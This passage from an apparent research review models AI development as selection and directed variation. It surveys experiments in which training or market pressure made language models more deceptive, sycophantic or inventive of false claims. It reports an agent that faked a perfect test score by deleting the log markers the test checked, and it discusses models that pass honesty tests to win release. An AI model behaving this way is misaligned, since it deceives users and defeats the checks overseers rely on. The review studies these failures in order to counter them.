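Bova and colleagues suggest paying every inspector by default and taking the money back from any that miss an unsafe developer. Good inspectors then earn their fee even when their presence has deterred all developers from being unsafe. In the model, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of good tests. The scheme also requires a government that can discover what the inspectors missed, so it still depends on accurate judgement, now by the government.

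A catch rate of about 0.6 gave the best results on average over a wide range of risks and speeds. A higher rate deterred unsafe development even where it was beneficial in the model. When Bova and colleagues added harm to the public equal to 20% of the benefits of getting the technology quickly, over-regulation mattered much less, and higher catch rates and payments became worthwhile.

Bova and colleagues also find that harsh punishment can compensate for a low catch rate, the opposite of Lo and Zhao's warning. In Bova's model, inspectors miss unsafe developers but never accuse safe ones, while Lo and Zhao's judges make both kinds of error. If Lo and Zhao's judges missed 40% of self-directed models but never penalized compliant ones, every penalty above about 0.17 would work, including a total ban. So before making penalties harsher, a regulator needs to know how often its test fails good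 models, not just its overall error rate.

Developers could also commit to safety standards voluntarily and accept punishment if they break their word. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes this, using the same race model. Bova and colleagues point out that such commitments don't account for harm to outsiders, so they can't replace government standards where that harm is large.

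Users also judge the companies that make AI. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between the two and defines trust as checking less often. If users trust companies completely, the companies can shift more and more risk onto them. Making checks easier helps because users can then keep monitoring, which gives companies a reason to stay reliable.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of the race. Each round, unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps and safe development moved them one step. Players who always chose unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback if they won or tied. Under the simple race model's thresholds, imitation should favour unsafe play at a 60% risk and safe play at a 90% risk, at least when the prize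 is very large.

The players chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%. Their attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those in the lead.

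Earlier race models often left out such reactions. *To regulate or not* included developers who copy their rival's last move, but found that they made no difference in a short race. Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce the general pattern only qualitatively, using a model with two kinds of reactive player and a lot of random behaviour. Their results suggest that a regulator may achieve more by reducing the pressure to catch up than by raising an already high penalty.

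The players were volunteers in a short game, with no employees, investors or customers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same kind of game to leading language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did. It stresses that the game doesn't fully represent a real AI company. The race models also give nearly everything to one winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that several advanced AI systems may coexist instead. A developer who came second would then still have a business, and so would have less reason to cut corners.

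## Changing the variants as well as choosing among them

A farmer has to choose among the cows that happen to be born. AI developers have more control because they choose the text and tasks they train each variant on before anyone tests it. They might want to make it more honest, more popular with users or better at writing code. Making variants with an aim like this is called directed variation, and it can change the average value score even if every model leaves the same number of successors.

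### Guided variation in human culture

Researchers who applied evolutionary mathematics to human culture faced a similar complication. People often improve a technique before teaching it, so the learner gets a different version from the one the teacher learned. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called this guided variation. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes it as a process in which individuals change a trait in a non-random direction, by trial and error or by reasoning, then pass on the result without favouring any version.

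In guided variation, people alter a trait themselves, whereas in content bias they compare the existing versions and adopt the ones they prefer. Content bias works like selection, so its strength depends on how much the versions differ. Guided variation doesn't need any differences. If everyone alters a trait in the same direction, the whole population soon has the altered trait. Similarly, an auditor can't get a more honest model by choosing among ten equally dishonest ones, but the developer can give all ten more honesty training.

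A change can have a consistent direction without being an improvement. People who retell Cinderella rarely repeat it word for word, but they keep putting the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother back in, perhaps because these are easy to remember. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes this convergent transformation from guided variation and compares it to mutation bias in biology, where some mutations arise more often than others. Similarly, a developer who trains models to please users may make them more flattering without meaning to. The training push δ includes such side effects because they also shift the value score.

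### How large a push must be

The training push adds to whatever selection achieves:

R = h²S + δ

Say that buyers favour less honest models, so S is −0.4σ, and that heritability is 0.5. Selection alone would lower mean honesty by 0.2σ per generation. A training push of 0.2σ cancels this:

R = 0.5 × (−0.4σ) + 0.2σ = 0

On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer has to add only two points per model generation to keep the mean steady. Without those points, the mean would fall by one standard deviation in five generations.

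The push needed from training is h² × 0.4σ, which is 0.04σ at a heritability of 0.1 and 0.36σ at 0.9. A developer using selection instead would need a selection differential of +0.4σ in both cases. Training is therefore most useful, compared with selection, for values that successors barely inherit.

A constant push is a simplification, because honesty training has less to correct in a model that is already honest. Suppose instead that training closes a fraction λ of the gap between each model's score and a target T. A parent with score z then has a successor with score:

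z′ = z + λ(T − z) = (1 − λ)z + λT

The slope on the parent's score is 1 − λ, so the heritability falls as training gets stronger. The push is λ(T − z̄), which shrinks as the mean approaches the target. With the same market differential of −0.4σ, the mean settles where the two effects cancel:

| Share of the gap that training closes (λ) | Heritability (1 − λ) | Final distance below the target |
|---|---|---|
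| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.6σ |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.2σ |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4σ |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04σ |

These figures assume that new differences between models keep the spread at σ. If so, a developer who retrains every successor thoroughly can almost ignore which of its models sold best.

The market can also change the training. If flattering models sell, a developer may cut back its honesty training, and rivals may do the same. New models are then trained less toward honesty, even if nobody chooses a less honest model as the parent. So a developer needs a commercial or legal reason to keep up the training, as well as the technical ability.

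### Is training a kind of breeding?

Training resembles breeding in that people decide what to reward and in which settings. A breeder can select for tameness, though it might not help an animal in the wild, just as a developer can reward a model for admitting ignorance, though that might not help it sell. The resulting behaviour suits the conditions they used and may not carry over to others. In reinforcement learning, the developer also has to wait for the behaviour to occur, because a reward can't strengthen an answer the model never gives.

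Gradient descent, the standard method for training AI models, gets more information from each trial than selective breeding does. A breeder who keeps the best of ten animals knows which one did best, but not which genes to change. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of a model's weights would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the weights at once. It can make thousands of these adjustments in less time than a breeder needs to produce one generation.

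Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that both methods fit one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the traits of a population or the weights of a model, and f is the slope of performance with respect to them. M determines how far a given slope moves each trait or weight, b is change from other sources, and ξ is random noise. In a breeding population, M is the table of the traits' variances and covariances among the candidates, so a trait that doesn't vary can't respond to selection. In the simplest form of gradient descent, M is a fixed step size, and the method needs only one model.

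Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing up change rather than an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to decide which comparison is better. That depends on what we count as the population. Soubki and colleagues counted the answers within one training run, and in that population reinforcement learning is selection. If we count whole models instead, the same run is directed variation, because it changes a successor before anyone decides whether to keep it. The average change across all parents, our δ, then belongs to b in Frank's equation.

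The practical difference for steering values is that training against a test can make the test less accurate. An auditor's accuracy ρ is a correlation among variants that already exist. Training creates new variants, and the correlation may not hold for them, because gradient descent can reinforce any change that raises the score. Training could double a model's honesty score while hardly changing its actual honesty.

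Rewarding the right behaviour may also not produce the right value. A model could give honest answers in training because it has learned to be honest, because it has learned to get high scores, or because it has another goal that it can pursue only if people release it. If the answers are the same, the reward strengthens all three tendencies. Which one prevails depends on what the model was like beforehand and how easily training can produce each one.

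Selection can help separate them if it uses evidence that training did not. A developer could set up situations in which a lie would earn a higher score and reject the variants that lie. This should catch most score-seekers, but a variant whose goal is to be released might recognise the test and pass it. If the developer keeps adjusting training until a variant passes, the test effectively becomes part of the training target and is less useful as a check.

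### How fast search reaches a target, right or wrong

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares the speeds of selection and directed change. In Lo and Zhao's model, each individual takes one of two actions with an inherited probability, and only those whose action suits that generation's conditions reproduce. A lineage that always takes the same action dies out the first time conditions suit the other one. The best inherited probability of taking an action therefore equals the chance that the action succeeds.

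At the start, that chance changes from 0.40 to 0.60 for one of the actions. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one. Lo and Zhao simulated how long the population takes to cut its shortfall in growth to 1% of the initial value:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | Nothing; inherited behaviour stays fixed | 145 |
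| Inherited learning | The others close 10% of their remaining gap in each generation and pass on the result | 22 |
| Directed search, one variant | Before learning, they make a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
| Directed search, ten variants | They make ten such variants and keep the best | 3.9 |

Selection is slow here mainly because the best behaviour starts out rare. By the model's formulas, the behaviour takes about 115 of the 145 generations to reach half the population. If one individual in ten had it at the start, the whole process would take about 60 generations. Learning avoids this delay and works even if no individual has the best behaviour at the start.

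Slow learning, however, can make adaptation take longer than selection alone. When learners close only 1% of the gap per generation, adaptation takes 223 generations. Learning makes the majority more like the well-adapted minority, so the minority loses much of the advantage that would have let it spread. A developer who slightly improves every lineage may similarly delay the replacement of bad lineages by good ones.

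The speed of directed search depends on two generous assumptions, that every variant moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. Lo and Zhao find that if the evaluator has the wrong target, the searching lineage approaches it exactly as fast as it would the right one.

Suppose the evaluator aims for 0.55 instead of 0.60. The lineage soon removes about 94% of its original shortfall, but the rest remains. The individuals who had the right behaviour from the start now multiply only about 0.5% faster per generation, so they need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. If the target were 0.20, they would need fewer than 30. Selection on real outcomes corrects large errors quickly and small ones very slowly. A nearly accurate test of AI values could therefore leave a small bias in place for as long as developers keep using it.

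The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system whose agents rewrite their own code, provides a real example of a flawed evaluation. Lo and Zhao report that one agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the log markers the test relied on. More search would not have fixed the problem, because the score was already perfect.

### When AI systems design their successors

Harris considers what happens if AI systems design the next generation and people decide only how much computing power each program's descendants get. People then control S in the equation R = h²S + δ, while the AI systems determine δ and, through how they design successors, h².

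This could leave people with little influence. Suppose the AI designers lower honesty by 0.2σ per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, people can hold honesty steady with a selection differential of 0.4σ. But Harris expects that advanced systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents. If heritability falls to 0.1, people need a differential of 2σ. If the test's accuracy is 0.5, they can keep only about one candidate in 12,000.

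#### Judging a program by its descendants

Harris represents AI development as a tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the computing power that people give its descendants. Its lineage exponent is the average factor by which its lineage grows per generation in the long run, calculated as the geometric mean, over the generations, of its descendants' average fitness.

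Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. A's lineage then stays at 3 times its original size, while B's reaches 3.4 times by the third generation and keeps growing. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's descendants eventually make up nearly the whole population. An auditor who tests only the current programs could prefer A, because A's disadvantage is in the programs it designs.

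No program can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestors, because any growth among its descendants also counts as growth in its ancestors' lineages. The exponent therefore measures a lineage's long-run potential, which each design choice can preserve or reduce.

Fitness doesn't have to increase. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, people have no better alternative to select. Harris shows that a condition called η-locking prevents this if fitness has an upper limit. The condition requires each program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Average fitness then converges on the highest value that any line of programs can reach or approach.

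Suppose the maximum fitness is 10 and η is 0.1. Locked copies with a fitness above 9.5 multiply by more than 9.5 in each generation. Unlocked programs can be just as fit, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 9. Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less also multiply more slowly than the locked copies above 9.5, so those copies take over. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 10.

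A developer could create something like a locked copy by saving a model's weights, but archiving the model would not be enough, because the developer would have to keep giving it computing power in every generation. Locking also preserves whatever earns computing power, whether or not it is good for people. Even when almost all programs are near the maximum, an occasional bad one could do enough harm to outweigh the benefits of the rest.

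#### Rewarding deception by mistake

Harris then divides a program's fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving its evaluators. Total fitness is the sum of the two parts, and programs pass them on independently. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their maximum, because total fitness can't reach its maximum unless each part does.

Suppose capability can earn a program up to 8 units of computing power and deception up to 2 more. A fully capable, honest program gets 8 units, while an equally capable, deceptive one gets 10 and so multiplies 25% faster. If the deceptive type starts at 1% of the population, it reaches half in about 21 generations. If deception earned only 0.1 units, this would take about 370 generations. Better evaluators can therefore greatly delay the spread of deception even if they can't completely remove the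 reward for it.

The result assumes that a program can have any combination of capability and deception. If a program had to give up more than one unit of capability for each unit it earned by deception, the fittest program would be honest. Imposing such a tradeoff could therefore work as well as detecting deception, much as costly display widened the range of useful penalties in Lo and Zhao's other model.

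Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving people. He acknowledges that they could still exploit flaws in the task (reward hacking), but thinks this would not specifically favour programs that deceive human evaluators.

The proposal has some merit for capabilities that software can check, such as writing valid proofs, but it does much less for values. Scores on a mathematics test may have almost no correlation with honesty, so selecting on them would leave honesty to the training push and to market selection. The agent that removed its log markers also shows that automatic checks can reward hiding a fault. A more useful version would test honesty directly, using facts that the evaluators already know, and keep the records where the tested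 system can't alter them. People would still have to use their judgement to choose the facts and the situations.

### Can an engineered personality last?

In *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, Vallier (2025) argues that developers can't keep AI aligned just by giving it a good personality at the start. In his model, lineages have fixed types of goals, and the types that earn more become more common. He assumes that aligned types earn less than unaligned ones in competition, so the ratio of aligned to unaligned types shrinks exponentially towards zero.

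The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If customers punish dishonest models enough, as passengers punished unsafe airlines, aligned types earn more and the same mathematics favours them. Vallier accepts this and lists it as one of three ways to avoid the conclusion: making aligned behaviour profitable, suspending the competition for resources, or restricting how the systems may be modified.

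Continued training is another way out, because the theorem is about types that never change. Suppose aligned models multiply by 1 − s for every 1 of the unaligned, and developers successfully retrain a fraction m of the unaligned successors in each generation. The aligned share p stops changing when:

p = m/s

If alignment reduces growth by 10% and developers retrain 5% of the unaligned successors, half the population stays aligned. If they retrain 10% or more, the whole population becomes aligned. With no retraining, the aligned share falls to zero, as in Vallier's theorem. So a personality that developers engineer can disappear unless they restore it in every generation.

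This works only if retraining changes the models' goals and not just their behaviour in tests, and if someone keeps paying for it. A developer under competitive pressure might stop retraining for the same reason that Vallier expects aligned models to lose.

### Whether AI-made variants differ enough

When AI systems make the variants, there may be less variety to select from. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly alter short programs that control an agent on a grid. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection, and ran each chain for 300 changes.

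In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The models mostly swapped details, such as left for right, and often repeated short cycles. Prompt wording and model choice affected how quickly this happened but did not prevent it. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the program showed no comparable convergence, so the language models themselves seem to cause the repetition.

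Gurkan and colleagues looked only at the structure of programs, not at what they did, so the experiment is indirect evidence about values. If AI-designed models turned out more alike in their values, both steering and market selection would weaken. For example, the earlier release gate keeps the top fifth of candidates on a test with an accuracy of 0.5. With a spread of 10 points, its selection differential is 7 points. If the spread fell to 4 points and the random error in the test stayed the same, the accuracy would drop to about 0.22, because the error would hide more of the true differences, and the differential would fall to about 1.3 points.

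If buyers still responded the same way to a given difference in honesty, market selection would shrink from −4 points to about −0.6. The net differential would fall from +3 points to about +0.6, ignoring the small loss of variance at the gate. At a heritability of 0.5, a training push of −0.5 points would be enough to make honesty decline, compared with −1.5 points before.

Some systems that evolve programs with language models try to preserve variety, for example by keeping an archive of different solutions or rejecting new ones that are too similar to the old. A developer could do the same with candidate models, but would need to measure variety in the values it wants to select. Variety in writing style alone would not help an auditor select for honesty. The developer would want every candidate to refuse to help build weapons, however, and would have to rely on training for that.

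## Experiments that put language models through rounds of selection

Gurkan and colleagues left selection out of their chains of program changes, but other researchers have included it. In their experiments, a judge, a test or a simulated market determines what a language model learns or copies next, and the researchers measure how its behaviour changes. Most of these experiments select among answers or prompts instead of whole models. But the rounds are short enough to repeat hundreds of times, which no developer could do with flagship models.

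### A judge that keeps two answers in six

The fullest test of the breeder's equation on a model's values is a five-week project by a single researcher, who used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned them to have either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge picked its top two, and the researcher trained the model on those. Before the next round, the researcher measured the value on separate prompts.

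For gambling, the value score was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, it was a rating from 0 to 1 of how the model described its own coding habits, so it did not measure the code the model wrote.

The researcher recorded the spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the value score among the six answers. The researcher also recorded the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value score, which the project calls agreement. Agreement is the same as the accuracy ρ, except that the judge may not be trying to measure the value.

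The selection differential is S = iρσ, where i is the selection intensity, ρ is the agreement and σ is the spread. Keeping the best two of six draws from a bell curve gives an intensity of about 0.95, so S should be close to agreement times spread. Across 367 rounds, that product accounted for 80% of the variance in the actual differentials. If the judge kept only the best of six, the intensity would be 1.27 and the product would be about a fifth too low.

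Suppose half the answers to each prompt gamble, so the spread is 0.5, and agreement is 0.4. The two answers the judge keeps should then gamble about 20 percentage points more often than all six do on average, or about 70% of the time. The project's rule predicts that the model's score in the next round will equal the mean score of the kept answers, which here is also 70%. In breeding terms, this is equivalent to a realized heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, the rule's forecasts were off by 0.081 on average, while a forecast of no change was off by 0.128.

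A heritability near 1 is plausible when a model trains directly on the chosen answers, but the evidence for it is fairly loose. The score moved by only 0.128 in an average round, so an error of 0.081 could easily mask a training push of a few hundredths. This heritability also describes inheritance from a set of answers to the model trained on them, which may be much stronger than inheritance from one commercial model to its successor.

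The researcher then tried to forecast whole runs from first-round measurements alone, applying the rule repeatedly while holding those measurements fixed. The forecasts of the final score were off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. It helped that selection produced most of its effect in the first few rounds and then levelled off. When the researcher added random noise to the model, its 80% bands contained 89% of the final scores.

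Two interventions suggest that a selector can still redirect a model late in a run. In one run, with the base model (the model before fine-tuning) as judge, the score had climbed nearly to the top of the gambling scale. The researcher then replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and the score fell. In the other case, the answers had become so alike that the judge had little to choose between. Mixing in answers from the base model restored the variety, and the score began to move again. Each was a single experiment, and the replacement judge made no mistakes, which no real auditor could guarantee.

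Most of the remaining forecast error came from drift in agreement, because training kept changing the answers the judge compared. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, this drift raised some scores and lowered others.

Soubki and colleagues saw a similar split in their arithmetic experiment with hints in the prompts. When the training hints were right half the time, one run in three ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two runs in three did. Sycophancy stayed near zero when the training hints were mostly wrong or there were none.

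In a second experiment, estimates from Price's equation correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes in features inside the model. But the equation requires the model from before and after each update, so a developer could not have used it to predict which run would turn sycophantic. An auditor would have to keep measuring the correlation during training.

### What a small test costs

The judge in those runs compared answers, but many self-improving systems instead propose a change to themselves, score it on a small test and keep it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the breeder's equation to such loops. In each generation, small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions, and the loop kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600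 questions that the loop never used, to see which changes were real improvements.

With a 16-question test, the true selection differential was 1% to 51% of the one the loop measured. If test scores are true scores plus random noise, this ratio is the square of the selection accuracy, which therefore ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. After up to 20 generations, the loops' own scores exceeded their real accuracy on the task by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

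In a task that involved sorting bank customers' queries, the measured gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the current version. A bad rewrite does no harm if the loop rejects it, but a loop with a noisy test will sometimes accept one.

Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs, because they also rejected real improvements. Larger tests increased the smaller model's gain in real accuracy on question classification from 13.7 points to 24.2, but made no clear difference in grade-school mathematics. In Eicher's simulation, too, accuracy mattered more than strength of selection.

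Hu and Tang measured skill, not values. The problem is probably worse for values, since few tests of honesty have answers as clear as those to mathematics problems. Hu and Tang's most practical suggestion, which is easy to apply to values too, is to score the first and latest versions on 64 questions that played no part in selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

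### Simulated markets

A market selects agents by profit, without anyone scoring their values. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built one from 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

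One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote. In a neutral version without money, two random agents were replaced in each round by rewritten copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times:

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Surviving lineages, out of 20 |
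|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The token charge ruined accuracy, although no rule penalized accurate agents. Models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected against correct ones. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", which discourages writing out the steps. The agents did not know the rules, had no memory and received no feedback, so the loss of accuracy did not require any strategy on their part.

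The neutral version serves as the control line that breeders use. Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points without selection, apparently because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but if it is real, it is a training push in favour of accuracy. In that case, the token market lowered accuracy by about 56 points relative to the control, twice the observed drop, while the fines raised it by only about 28.

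That second figure is probably too low. The market with fines replaced 0.74 agents per round on average, compared with two in the neutral version, so rewriting had fewer chances to raise accuracy. The token market replaced 1.99, so its comparison with the neutral version is fairer.

Selection in the token market was also severe. An agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, and even in the last round the average agent wrote 160 and lost 60 units. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Restoring accuracy at that point would have depended mostly on new variation from rewriting.

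Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation that researchers already knew about, and their agents' accuracy is more a skill than a value. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to studying a value and to selecting among whole models. Language models played a game in which group members pay into a common fund and all risk a loss if the fund misses its target. When payoffs within a single group determined which models spread, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At a 90% risk of loss, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups chosen at random.

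In larger populations, selection favoured another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at moderate and high risk. When it played against copies of itself, it achieved the best result for the group at those risks. So selection among the same models in the same game could favour or disfavour cooperation, depending on which rivals each model faced. The winner could also change when a candidate left the population. The break-even condition for steering, iρ > m, assumes that a model's success doesn't depend on its rivals, which was not true here.

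### Training on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a simulated audience to select the text that language models were trained on. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news. Each model wrote two versions for each of 1,024 items per task, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Keeping one of two versions is mild selection, with an intensity of 0.56, and there was only one round.

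The instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the results on new items. The table gives the percentage of texts with each fault before training and after training with the second method:

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
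| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou mostly report relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, and these make some small effects sound large. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation, for example, amounts to about four extra pitches in 1,024. Its pitches also became barely more persuasive, winning 50.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The reported margins of error come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if El and Zou repeated the training.

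The correlation between winning and dishonesty evidently also depends on the audience. Each simulated audience member in the main experiment had a short biography. When El and Zou replaced these biographies with demographic profiles (age, income, education and so on), misrepresentation and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

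Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou suggest real customers might still resist some of the dishonesty, because they have knowledge a simulated audience lacks and can punish false claims.

Reinforcement learning over many steps produced much larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The reward was almost entirely the change in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a second model could check which claims the prosecutor had made up. When the juror was hard to convince, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps.

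Wei and colleagues also found that misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the tactics most associated with successful persuasion, but so were some honest tactics, including logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found the same side effect in a bargaining experiment, where training a model to get better prices as a buyer or a seller lowered its honesty in that role.

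*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". Its agents bid for contracts, reflected on the result and rewrote their own instructions. When GPT-5 had no guidance on honesty, its win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. But the agents revised their instructions only once, and no population of honest and deceptive agents competed over generations, so the experiment could not test whether deception is evolutionarily stable.

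Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their strategy towards honesty. These agents often won, and Gemini won every contract. They were deceptive in fewer turns, about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort. But they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so the guidance may have failed to make these two models honest.

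### Steering against a reward for dishonesty

A few experiments set a reward for honesty against a reward for something else and come close to measuring a break-even point. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models on logic problems where bluffing could also earn a reward. The experimenters varied the ratio of two rewards, r/b, and predicted that honesty would collapse near 1/p, where p is the model's success rate before this training. Simple arithmetic gives the same threshold if r is the reward for a genuine solution and b the reward for a bluff, because honest work then earns p × r on average, which exceeds b only if r/b is above 1/p.

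The measured thresholds were close to the predictions. On problems with proofs two steps deep, one model succeeded 77% of the time, so the reward for a genuine solution had to be about 1.30 times the reward for a bluff. After the experimenters raised the model's success rate to 86%, the predicted ratio fell to 1.16. Honesty sometimes survived slightly below the threshold, perhaps because the model's success rate kept rising during training. More capable models may therefore need a smaller extra reward for honest work, at least on problems where software can tell a solution from a bluff.

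Wei and colleagues tried several remedies for dishonesty. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty combined advice on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples to train on, and a penalty in the reward for dishonest tactics. This combination worked better than any one of the three alone. In breeding terms, the advice and examples are directed variation, while the penalty changes what selection favours. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims did not reliably make them more honest.

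Soubki and colleagues propose a similar penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the unwanted trait from the reward, but they did not test it. The penalty applies breeders' selection index to a model's answers.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied agents that had a business incentive to deceive. They did so in 51% of cases. Fine-tuning on examples chosen for honesty lowered this modestly, to 40%. None of the other training methods tested clearly changed how often the agents deceived.

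Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, changed the market rather than the models' weights. Their agents invented product features in 63% to 80% of the listings they wrote, despite instructions to be honest. The platform could not check the claims, so it lowered sellers' ratings based on customer complaints, some of which were mistaken. It ignored complaints up to the level an honest seller would receive by chance, which protects honest sellers from the kind of error that makes harsh penalties backfire in Lo and Zhao's model.

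Seller agents with low ratings sold less. When their rating fell, they also received a note asking them to reconsider what might have caused the drop, and they then invented far fewer features. Agents whose ratings stayed high regardless of what they wrote kept inventing features. The agents adjusted their behaviour to the penalty within a session, and no model left more successors than another. If a platform dropped the penalty, there would be little reason to expect the agents to stay honest.

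None of these experiments has both an auditor and a market selecting from the same population of models, with a selection differential measured for each, and no other published experiment appears to either. The gambling project came close by using two judges, but they acted one after the other. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up that could fill the gap, in which a market charges models for tokens and also fines them for mistakes.

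The results allow a rough prediction for a market that both charges for tokens and fines mistakes. The careful agents at the end of the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the terse agents at the end of the token market, and made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. Under both charges, careful agents would earn more than terse ones if the fine exceeded 283 / 0.84, or about 337 units. If an auditor checked only one answer in ten, the fine would have to exceed about 3,370 units. The experimenters would also need to pay more than 100 units per answer, or both types would go bankrupt.

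## Measurements of what new models inherit from old ones

When the gambling project trained a model on its own chosen answers, the next round inherited almost the whole selection differential. A commercial successor may get its weights, training answers and recipe from different sources, and these channels can differ in how faithfully they pass on a value. Researchers have studied several of the channels separately, but hardly any measured heritability, the slope of successors' scores on their parents' scores. Most only checked whether successors resemble their parents, which is weaker evidence of inheritance because shared data or a shared developer can also make models alike.

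### Families of published models

Many developers who publish models on the website Hugging Face record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models, with some trees nearly 40 generations deep. They then compared the models' metadata, such as labels for licence, language and task.

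Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If labels changed at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would have its own changes. Laufer and his colleagues conclude that labels change quickly and in consistent directions.

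Suppose each successor's score on a numerical trait equals its parent's score plus the same training push δ and an independent random change with standard deviation s. The average squared difference is then δ² + s² between parent and successor, and 2s² between siblings. So siblings are more alike than parent and successor only if the push is larger in size than s.

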